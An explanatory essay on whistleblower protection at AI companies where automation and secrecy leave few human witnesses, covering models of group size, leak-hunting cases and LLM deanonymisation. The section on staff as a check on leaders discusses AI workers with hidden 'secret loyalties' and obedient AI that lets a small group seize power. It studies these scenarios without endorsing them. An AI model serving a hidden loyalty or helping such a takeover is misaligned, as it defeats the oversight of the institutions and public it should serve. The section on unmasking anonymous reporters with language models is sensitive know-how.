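# Whistleblower protections when only a handful of people can see an AI company's conduct

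## What whistleblower law does, and why an AI company may have few human witnesses

A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it, either inside the organisation or to an outside body. Many countries protect whistleblowers by law because regulators and courts often have no other way to find out what happens inside a company, and because employers have many ways to punish an employee who talks. Legislators mostly had large employers in mind, such as hospitals, banks and factories, where dozens of people may have seen the same thing.

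Companies that build advanced AI may come to have few human witnesses to their conduct, because they are automating much of their own work and have strong reasons, some of them good, to limit their most sensitive projects to a few people. A law that works tolerably well for one witness among five thousand may do far less for one among five. The employer can more easily work out who made a report, and if all five stay silent, nobody else can report what happened.

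### How a whistleblower law works

Suppose an engineer at an AI company runs a safety test on a new model, and the model fails. A month later she reads in the company's published safety report that the model passed. She raises it with her manager, who tells her to drop it, and she then writes to a state regulator. Three weeks later the company fires her.

Whether the law protects a whistleblower depends first on who she is. Ordinary employees usually qualify, while contractors, job applicants and former staff qualify under some laws but not others. A law can also distinguish between jobs. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its main protection for employees who handle certain safety risks. Protection also depends on what she reported. Many laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, so if no statute forbids a company from misstating safety test results, she may have no protection however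 dangerous the model is. Other laws also cover reports of serious dangers to the public.

Her protection also depends on whom she told. Her manager is part of an internal channel, meaning a route for reports within the company, and the regulator is an external channel. Laws differ on which of these they cover, and they protect a report to a journalist less often and on stricter terms. Finally, most laws require her to have had reasonable grounds for what she believed, but not to have been right. She would normally keep her protection even if the company had quietly repeated the test and the model had passed the second time. Her own test logs give her much stronger grounds than a story she overheard at lunch, so it matters a great deal how many people are insiders, meaning people with first-hand access to the conduct.

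A report that meets all the conditions is a protected disclosure, and it is unlawful for the employer to retaliate against someone for making it, whether by dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or any other harm. The engineer can complain to a labour agency or go to court, and if she wins she may get her job back, her lost wages and sometimes damages. But to win, she has to connect the dismissal to the report, which in many legal systems means showing that the company knew or suspected she was the source. The company will answer that it dismissed her for poor work or for mishandling confidential files. Any remedy comes late, often years after her salary stopped.

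She might try to avoid all this by hiding her name, through either an anonymous report or a confidential one, which people often confuse. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but must not tell. An unsigned letter keeps the engineer's name from everyone, but the regulator cannot ring her to ask which test she meant, and if the company works out who wrote it, she may struggle to prove that the company knew. If she signs the letter and requests confidentiality, the regulator can ask questions, but she has to trust everyone who handles the file. Either letter could still identify her by its contents. If it quotes a log that only five people could open, the company can narrow its search to those five.

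A ban on retaliation also covers only how the employer treats the engineer, and doesn't require anyone to do anything about the test. The regulator could read her letter and never reply, the company could release the model on schedule, and neither would have broken the ban. Some laws separately require follow-up on reports, and an agency may have its own powers to investigate. But someone who risks a career to report a danger to the public can be well protected as a whistleblower and still change nothing.

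Let N be the number of insiders for a particular instance of conduct, regardless of how many people the company employs. If the engineer's company has 5,000 employees, but only she and four colleagues had access to the test logs, then N is five for the misreported test. N can be small because few people do the work or because few people are allowed to see it.

### Automation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its work AI does. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. In June, The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These figures alone are weak evidence of how many human witnesses there are, since an engineer who directs and reviews the code has still seen it.

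Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from around 1% in the first months of the year. The estimate draws on ratings from Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a September Reuters report carried by KSL, adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but that Claude worked fully autonomously on none of it.

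People were still around all of this work in August, but it is less clear how much of it they saw. KSL also reported that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the company screened every action they took before it went ahead. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. That comes to over 21,000 blocked actions, which is a lot for people to look into, even without the billion that went through.

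*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues at the company (2026), found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents and by monitoring the flow of work instead of the work itself. This may matter for whistleblower law sooner than any fall in headcount. An employee can be formally in charge of work that no one has read, in which case a particular act has no human witnesses (N = 0), even at a company with thousands of staff. Logs may exist, but no employee can report the act to a regulator until someone opens them and recognises what they contain.

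Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts seem to conflict, but the October figures are more useful here because they measure how often a person took part.

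OpenAI's figures fall in between. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI called humans "still central to AI development". Agents did best at checking training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, and a person doing that job might notice something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

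The evidence so far suggests that a laboratory running with almost no people is not very near. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, tested whether AI agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, even though the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). A comparison with a single innovation is a weak basis for a forecast, but it does test invention, the part of the job that code-writing figures leave out.

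Leading AI developers still employ many people. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. An AI company with only a handful of people is therefore mostly a projection, but one the companies themselves take seriously. Anthropic has said that firms of 100 people will likely come to do the work of 10,000 or more. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing for its stock-market listing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

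### Secrecy

A company can also limit the number of witnesses without any advance in AI. One with thousands of employees can already use access permissions to restrict a project to five of them.

A company will often have a legitimate reason to restrict access to a frontier model, because the model is worth stealing and a rival or foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive anyone who can use it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a report from the research institute Forethought on how a small group might use AI to seize power. It predicts that access will narrow as models become more dangerous. Today many employees can use versions of a model with few safety restrictions. In future, the report argues, even employees may lose full access to the strongest capabilities in fields such as hacking and weapons research, while a chief executive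 could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability. Restricting access to prevent theft also reduces the number of potential witnesses, and nobody can tell from the access list alone which of the two the company intended.

Secrecy inside a big company leaves more traces than automation does. Colleagues notice that a team has stopped talking about its work, or that a large block of computing time has gone to a project nobody will name. But these colleagues are not part of the secret work and have only a suspicion, which a law that requires reasonable grounds for belief may not cover.

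Until now, secrecy has also been limited by the number of people needed to do the work. If a project needs sixty engineers, sixty engineers will know something about it. Automation makes secrecy easier because each task an agent takes over reduces the number of people a secret project needs. A company could cut that number from sixty to five without automating everything.

### Staff as a check on leaders

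Forethought's argument for worrying about this starts from the observation that leaders depend on other people. A dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, and a chief executive needs engineers. Because those people can refuse or tell someone, their reluctance to do illegal or unethical things has limited what leaders could get away with. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military coup in Ghana. Discontent spread so widely through society that the new rulers, who could not run the country without cooperation, eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

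AI workers could remove that dependence if they were good enough to replace the staff and followed the leader's instructions. The report describes a scenario in which no one has malicious aims. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management says these would hurt productivity and rejects them. The system will then carry out unethical but lawful instructions, including some that the old engineers would have objected to.

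The AI workers might also have what the paper calls a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve the institution. The paper argues that building one into a prominent model would currently take so much technical work that somebody would almost certainly notice. An executive whose AI systems did all of that work would not face this problem. The paper also describes a small group developing weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". Even a perfectly drafted whistleblower law could make no difference to such a project, because there would be nobody for it to protect.

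There are serious doubts about this, including several that the paper itself raises. The risks it describes all depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when it was written. Systems have improved a great deal since, but the figures from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI suggest that staff remain hard to replace where research takes judgement. The paper also concedes that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them obey the law and ordinary ethical norms. A model that refuses an unlawful order provides part of the check that a reluctant engineer did, and one that reported the order would provide more. It is doubtful that anyone should rely on this, however, because the leaders giving such orders would have a large say in the model's training.

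Human staff, however, may never have been much of a check. In the same interview, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly side with whoever they expect to win. A small faction can succeed against the wishes of the majority if each member of the majority thinks the others have already accepted it. Employees can misread one another in the same way. If hundreds of people will go along with something that most of them privately dislike, replacing them with machines removes less protection than the argument implies. It still removes some, because a leader whose workers are all obedient software doesn't have to worry, as the faction does, that one of them will speak up and show the others that not everyone has accepted the plan.

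People other than staff can also restrain an executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), an independent trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's board, although the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Directors and evaluators could add to the number of human witnesses, but they learn much of what they know from employees, and evaluators will not ask to see a project they do not know exists.

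The doubts about timing are a strong objection to the coup scenario, because a leader would need machines that can replace an army or a civil service to seize a country with AI. They are a much weaker objection to the narrower point that matters for whistleblower law. A manager can misreport a safety test as long as few people saw it, and companies can already limit who sees a test.

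## How the number of insiders affects the chance that one reports

When five people know that a company misreported a safety test, fewer people might report it than when fifty know. Each of the five may also feel more responsible, because nobody else is likely to act, and more afraid, because the company has fewer people to suspect. The simple mathematical models below help to show how these effects combine. Most of their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely an AI company's staff are to report anything.

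### Independent choices

Suppose that each insider has the same chance p of reporting and decides without regard to the others. All N of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each insider independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is about 23% with five insiders, 64% with twenty, and nearly 100% with 5,000. For five insiders to match the 64% chance with twenty, each would need an 18.5% chance of reporting, which is nearly four times as high.

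The model's weak point is its assumption that insiders decide independently. They work for the same boss, have often signed the same contract, and have probably heard the same story about the last person who complained. If one threat can silence all of them, having many insiders raises the chance of a report by less than the formula suggests. Suppose that half of all companies frighten everyone into silence, while in the other half each insider has a 10% chance of reporting. The average chance per insider is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report drops from 64% to 44% with twenty insiders, and only from 23% to 20% with five.

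### How long a secret lasts

Time matters too, because an insider who says nothing this year may talk next year. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. The chance L that a secret has come out after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here p is each person's chance of leaking the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose, and e is about 2.718. The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the earlier formula for independent choices, applied to a single year. For a small group, L is roughly N × p × t, so ten people keeping a secret for ten years are about as likely to leak it as a hundred people keeping it for one.

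Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one insider exposes a secret in a given year, from three scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for some 25 years before Peter Buxtun exposed them. At the FBI's forensic laboratory, Frederic Whitehurst revealed unsound methods that the bureau had known about for six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p. The result was about 4 in a million for both PRISM, which 30,000 people knew about, and Tuskegee, which 6,700 knew about. For the FBI case, with 500 people, it was sixty times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure.

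At that rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people has a little over a two-thirds chance of coming out within ten years. For ten people, the chance is about one in 2,400. Up to 125 people could keep a secret for a century with at most a 5% risk of exposure. Grimes concluded that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so more because few people know than because those people are unusually discreet.

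The 0.04% is not a reliable estimate, because it assumes that 30,000 people knew about PRISM. That was the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggested that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens, and objected that Grimes had no data on conspiracies of 10 or 20 people. Grimes overstated N on purpose, because a high N gives a low p, which gives conspiracy theorists the benefit of the doubt. Even then, a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would almost certainly have come out within four years. But with only ten insiders, the low p makes a leak look much less likely than it is.

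The FBI case shows how much the estimate depends on who is counted as an insider. Grimes's figure of 500 was the laboratory's modern staff, but only 28 examiners did the hair analysis that became the best-known part of the scandal. Using 500 in the equation gives a 2.4% chance that a secret held by ten insiders is exposed within a decade, while using 28 gives 35%. Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair analysis, so 28 is probably too low, but the range is so wide that the model is not very informative about a group of ten.

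There is also a bias in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointed out that Grimes could only use conspiracies that somebody had exposed. Including those that stayed secret would lower p.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes had let N fall over time as conspirators died, and on some of the resulting curves the chance that the secret was already out went down. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In March, Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that adds up the risk year by year as N changes. The results for a constant N did not change. The corrected version is the relevant one for a company that is automating its work. Cutting a secret project from sixty people to five reduces the risk of a leak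 from then on, but it can't undo the risk that built up while sixty people worked on it, and the 55 who left still know what they saw.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In both models, p is the same however many insiders there are. But people may be more willing to act when they know that nobody else will. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which a group needs only one volunteer and everyone would prefer it to be somebody else.

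Suppose that every insider wants the danger dealt with, so a report is worth b to each of them, no matter who makes it. The person who reports loses c, which is smaller than b, and so ends up with b − c. An insider who stays silent gets the full b if a colleague reports, and nothing if no one does.

If the insiders cannot agree on who should go first, the game has one equilibrium in which they all behave alike. Each stays silent with a probability q that makes reporting and silence equally attractive. The other N − 1 insiders all stay silent with probability q^(N − 1), so:

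b − c = b × (1 − q^(N − 1))

This simplifies to q^(N − 1) = c/b, which means that q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)). The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, or:

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

A lone insider always reports, because the benefit b is larger than the cost c. If the cost is half the benefit, the chance that nobody reports is 25% with two insiders, 42% with five and 49% with fifty. This chance rises because an insider is undecided between reporting and staying silent only when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b, however many others there are. For nobody to report, this insider must also stay silent, which is more likely in a bigger group.

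So far the expected loss from reporting has been the same whether there are five insiders or fifty, which ignores the greater risk of being identified in a small group. Suppose instead that a reporter who is caught loses 2b, and that the employer guesses who it was, with a one-in-N chance of being right. The expected loss is then c = 2b/N, and the chance that nobody reports is (2/N)^(N/(N − 1)). That is about 4% with fifty insiders, 17% with ten and 54% with three. With two insiders it is 100%, because the expected loss equals the benefit. If a reporter who is caught loses ten times what the report is worth to them, nobody in a group of ten or fewer will report.

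The table gives the chance that every insider stays silent under each set of assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Insiders (N) | Independent choice, p = 5% | Dilemma, fixed cost of b/2 | Dilemma, loss of 2b if caught | Dilemma, loss of b if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 86% | 35% | 54% | 19% |
| 5 | 77% | 42% | 32% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 46% | 17% | 8% |
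| 50 | 8% | 49% | 4% | 2% |

The last column shows what might happen if a whistleblower law compensated the reporter for half of their loss. The chance that nobody reports would fall by only two percentage points among fifty insiders, but from 32% to 13% among five. In this model, legal protection helps small groups most, provided that the insiders trust it. If they expect a remedy to come years late or not at all, they will still weigh a loss of 2b.

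The example also assumes that an insider whom the employer wrongly suspects loses nothing. If the employer instead punished someone on a guess, silent colleagues would run the same risk as the reporter once anyone had reported. In a group of three or more, insiders would then gain nothing by leaving the reporting to someone else. But employers usually investigate before they punish, and with only a few suspects they can often do better than guess.

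### Experiments on group size

Experiments confirm that people hold back when someone else could act. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019), one player in a bargaining game proposed how to divide a pot of money. Only the proposer and one or two insiders knew how large the pot was, and an insider could pay to reveal it to the others. Close to 60% did so when no one else could. When a second insider could do it instead, and the whistleblower had nothing to gain personally, the share fell to 20%. If two insiders each report 20% of the time, independently, at least one will report only 36% of the time, so in this case a single insider was a better safeguard than two. When insiders had a selfish reason to reveal the pot, a second one made no difference.

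In most of the other experiments, individuals also volunteered less often in larger groups, but the drop was too small to offset the larger number of potential volunteers. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much larger groups. In the experiment, 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each decided once whether to volunteer, at a cost of €5 or €8. If at least one member of a group volunteered, everyone in it received €10. At the lower cost, 67% of groups of three had a volunteer, very close to the 65% that the equilibrium formula gives. Every group of 15 or more also had one, although the formula gives only about 50%. In the group of about a hundred, 21% of people volunteered, when in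 theory fewer than 1% should have. There was only one group of that size at each cost, so the success rate for very large groups rests on little evidence. The result for groups of three is better supported, because there were 33 of them, and more relevant to a handful of insiders.

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, offers an explanation for the mixed results. In his version of the game, some people would pay the cost if they were alone and the rest never would. He tested it on 378 people in Hamburg, who could each give up €3 of their €10 so that a stranger received €5. Across all rounds, people paid 56% of the time when alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes. He then sorted them into pools of six and told them how many in their pool had paid when alone. Willing people relied on one another. In groups of three, they paid 40% of the time when most of the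 others in their pool were willing, and 60% when most were unwilling. The stranger was more likely to receive the money from one person alone than from a group only when about five in six members of the pool were willing.

Campos-Mercade found a similar threshold, of around 80%, when he reanalysed 80 studies of whether bystanders help someone in need. A group was more likely to help than a person alone in 48 of the studies, and less likely in 32. He warned that random noise would produce part of this pattern even without a real effect.

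It is hard to believe that four in five insiders at any company would risk their careers to report it. In Campos-Mercade's model, if willing people are rare and know it, each of them reports for certain, because they have no one else to rely on. The chance of a report is then the chance that the group contains at least one willing person, which is given by the formula for independent choices with the share of willing people in place of p. A lone witness does feel extra responsibility, but this probably makes up for the loss of other witnesses only where the staff are unusually conscientious.

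One workplace experiment suggests that people may ignore group size when they care about the task. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people online to identify hate speech in user comments and placed them in teams of 3, 30 or 300. If anyone on a team volunteered to rate another batch, the whole team received a bonus of €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered at every team size. Team size did affect volunteering among a separate set of workers, who were told that the extra ratings served no further purpose. Reporting a danger to the public has a purpose, so the experiment gives some support for treating insiders' choices as independent.

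But rating thirty more comments takes only a few minutes and doesn't put anyone's job at risk. In the Hamburg, Amsterdam–Valencia and online experiments, volunteers also gave up no more in a small group than in a large one. These experiments therefore don't test the greater risk of being identified, which most reduced the chance of a report in small groups in the worked example.

### Loyal insiders and lone witnesses

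The models also treat insiders as a random sample of the staff, although leaders choose whom to let in. Suppose that 5% of a company's employees would report a misreported safety test. If five people were picked at random, the chance that at least one would report is 23%. If the leaders avoid most of the likely reporters, so that only 1% of the people they pick would report, the chance falls to 5%. With sixty people at that same 1% rate, it would still be 45%, and the leaders would find it much harder to be so selective about sixty. Automation therefore reduces the chance of a report in two ways, by reducing the number of insiders and by letting leaders select them more carefully. Leaders may do this without bad intent, by picking colleagues they have known for years and who believe in the project.

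Some insiders would rather nobody reported. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that each of them benefits from a report, but an employee with millions of dollars in company shares could lose a great deal if a report delayed a model's release. For that person, b may be negative, and having fewer colleagues creates no sense of duty to report. People who took part in the conduct have even more to lose, as at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where members of the small inner circle had joined in the fraud. Grimes acknowledged that p will vary with how deeply people are invested in a secret.

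A company that restricts a project to five people also keeps out the people most likely to report it. These are people who are close enough to discover what is happening but were not selected for their loyalty to the project. At least 26 of the 28 hair examiners at the FBI laboratory had given misleading testimony, but Whitehurst, who exposed the laboratory, had taken no part in the fraud. Hagen, drawing on work by the philosopher M Dentith, notes that the same was true of Snowden and Buxtun, who worked for or within the institutions concerned and discovered what others were doing.

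A lone witness who does report has nobody to back up the story. Grimes assumed that any leak exposes a secret, but Hagen shows that this was untrue even of Grimes's own examples. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, the AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also revealed relevant information. Congress looked into Klein's allegations, but little came of these disclosures until Snowden produced documents. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, and Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded.

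Having few insiders reduces the chance of action much more when a report needs corroboration. Suppose that a regulator acts only if at least two insiders independently report the same thing, and that each has a 5% chance of reporting. The chance of at least two reports is 26% with twenty insiders and 2.3% with five. Going from twenty insiders to five therefore cuts the chance of at least two reports to about a twelfth of what it was, while the chance of at least one report falls to about a third.

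One report can lead to more evidence, because a regulator who receives it can question the other insiders, and some may confirm what they would never have volunteered. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves. Neither effect helps if there is only one insider or if the others are loyal to the company. A witness in that position needs documents, as Snowden did, and copying them may reveal the witness's identity to the employer.

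## How employers identify anonymous reporters

Employers can use records to identify a reporter, whereas the calculations on small groups assumed that they pick a suspect at random. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) points out that the modern workplace is heavily documented. Computers log who opened a file, who printed it and who wrote to whom, yet many companies expect never to find the source of a leak.

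Whether these records identify a reporter depends largely on how many suspects there are at the start. In the Reality Winner case, investigators started with six names and had a confession within days. The chief executive of Barclays had a security department to help him but no list of suspects, and he failed to identify the reporter.

### Six people who printed a report

In May 2017, Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence agency's office in Georgia, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to *The Intercept*, a news outlet. US whistleblower law does not protect giving classified documents to the press, and the government charged her with a crime. But an employer could use the same method to find someone whose report was lawful.

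The outlet contacted the agency on 30 May about a planned story and gave it a copy of the document. According to *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017), the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency therefore checked who had printed the report and found six people. It searched their desk computers, and only Winner's showed e-mail contact with the outlet. Garrick spoke to Winner at her home on 3 June, and she admitted sending the report.

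The e-mails that singled out the contractor had no apparent connection to the leak. They were a request to The Intercept for a podcast transcript and the outlet's confirmation, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*.

Having written to the outlet is weak evidence, and it was useful only because the list had just six people on it. If one employee in a hundred has written to the outlet for some innocent reason, a workforce of 30,000 would include 300 such people, far too many to interview. A list of six would probably include none, so a single match seems to identify the source. But if the real source had never written to the outlet, there would have been about a 5% chance that at least one of the other five had, and suspicion would have fallen on the wrong person. Winner's confession removed the doubt, but an employer who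 only wants to dismiss someone may not wait for a confession.

### The chief executive and the envelope

In June 2016 a board member at Barclays, the British bank, received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone claiming to be a long-term shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a senior executive the bank had hired, and about how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. Three days later a similar letter reached a Barclays office in New York, from people who said they were employees.

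According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, Staley asked the bank's security team on 28 June to find out who had written the first letter. The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal affairs, advised him not to, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him by telephone that the allegations appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and, without checking, told the security team that he had clearance to resume.

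The team sent the original envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. The team then tried to get video of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not get the video and had not identified the author. Staley asked whether there was any way to reply to the author.

*NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) reports the New York financial regulator's finding that a Barclays analyst obtained the postage details by enlisting a US postal inspector. The inspector was told that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity", but not that it was about the hiring of an executive. The PRA found that Staley did not pursue the second letter because he recognised that it might come from a whistleblower, while the New York regulator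 found that he had wanted to know who wrote each letter.

The PRA concluded that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. He was a subject of the complaint, so he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the investigation. He settled early, and the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him a combined £642,430. Barclays clawed back £500,000 of his bonus, and the New York regulator fined the bank $15 million. Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to report to the British regulators every year on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, under requirements that the Bank of England described as the first of their kind.

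The regulators acted even though the bank's investigators had found the allegations unsubstantiated and nobody had identified the author. They treated the search for the author as a failing in itself, which protects reporters more than a ban on retaliation that applies only once the employer has identified the reporter.

That protection worked partly because the search was hard. The letter could have come from anyone at Barclays, from a shareholder or, as Staley believed, from someone at his previous employer. He had to involve a security team, an analyst on another continent and the postal service, and each left evidence for the regulators. If only five executives had known what the letter described, he could have tried to work out who wrote it without anyone's help. Regulators can punish a chief executive for ordering a search, but they will struggle to prove that he deduced the writer's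 identity on his own.

### Why a list of five needs little shrinking

If each clue rules out half of the remaining suspects, an employer needs about twelve clues to identify one reporter among 5,000 people, but only two or three to identify one among five. Employers have four main kinds of clue, and group size affects each differently.

Access records do the most to shorten a long list of suspects, as they did in Winner's case. If only five people have access to a project, the company already has a list of five suspects when someone makes a report.

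A company can also give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document and see which version leaks. Using one of two words in each of three places produces eight versions, enough for five people to have one each. For 5,000 people it takes thirteen places, which software can handle easily. The method therefore works for groups of almost any size, but with five people a manager can do it without software or even a document, by telling each person a slightly different date.

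A favourite phrase may be enough for an employer to identify a reporter among five close colleagues, though writing style is a poor clue in a large workforce, where many people write alike.

The content of the report, such as a quoted test log, is the hardest clue to avoid, because a regulator needs details to act. A signature can also point to a single division, as when the second Barclays letter was signed "Concerned FIGers", after the bank's Financial Institutions Group. Confidentiality duties, such as those in EU law, prevent an authority from naming its source, but an employer can often infer the source from inspectors' questions.

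### What language models add

Skilled investigators have long been able to combine such clues, but AI has made it much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written and asked it to search the web for the author. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

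People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so the success rate is likely to be lower for whistleblowers. The effect of group size is more informative. In a second experiment, a model matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, set so that about 90% of its answers were correct. It found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. If being one of 89,000 people offers so little protection, being one of a few thousand employees does not offer much either.

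Lermen and colleagues also point out that an investigator makes more mistakes when the author may not be among the candidates. Someone searching the internet rarely knows whether the author is among them, but an employer whose secret has leaked from a five-person project can be fairly sure that the source is one of the five or someone they told.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether a language model could use a scientific paper's title and abstract to pick out its author from five researchers in the same field. The model ranked the right person first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty graduate researchers managed only 11% on the same task, which is worse than guessing, so they are a weak benchmark. The model could also narrow the five to about two, on average, and that shortlist included the author in 62% of cases,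 compared with about 40% for two names picked at random.

This is far from proof of authorship. But Gloire and Mitra used models trained before the papers came out in 2024 and 2025, and gave them only each paper's abstract. They were testing whether an author can be identified by choice of problem and method, rather than by style. An employer would have a stronger model and much more material to compare.

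Research on identifying authors by their style has produced mixed results. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a 2025 review, describes a method that picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time, using one writing sample from each. For computer code, *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports about 65% accuracy among 500 programmers, again using one sample from each, though coding style matters less at a company where AI writes most of the code. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), Habib, Adewumi and colleagues found small open models too weak for reliable attribution. Results depend heavily on the model. In an earlier test they cite, GPT-4 scored 84% and an open model from Mistral only 11%.

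In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from unpublished text, including some from her schooldays (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model named her every time from 150-word passages but could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names. One person who repeated the test on lesser-known bloggers found that the model sometimes needed much longer passages (*Claude knows who you are*). Another noticed that a different Claude model did worse than Opus 4.7 (in the discussion *Claude doesn't know who you are*).

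Few engineers have published much, but Piper's result is still relevant to them because their employer has years of their e-mails and chat messages. The employer can give a model samples from all five suspects, whereas an outsider depends on the author having written something public.

### Looking for leakers at OpenAI

At least one AI company reportedly uses a language model in this way, although it focuses on access rather than style. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 story in The Information, which reported that OpenAI's security team gives the model a news article about the company's internal affairs. The model, which can read internal documents and employees' e-mails and Slack messages, searches for files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The story came from one person familiar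 with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

This is essentially the audit that identified the six people in Winner's case, extended to conversations. In *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, Palazzolo quotes former employees as saying that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly uses Slack to discuss their work, so the audit can cover a great deal. The model's list of suspects may be too long to be useful if a secret has spread through dozens of channels, and an administrator could find the names without AI if it was discussed in a single channel with five members.

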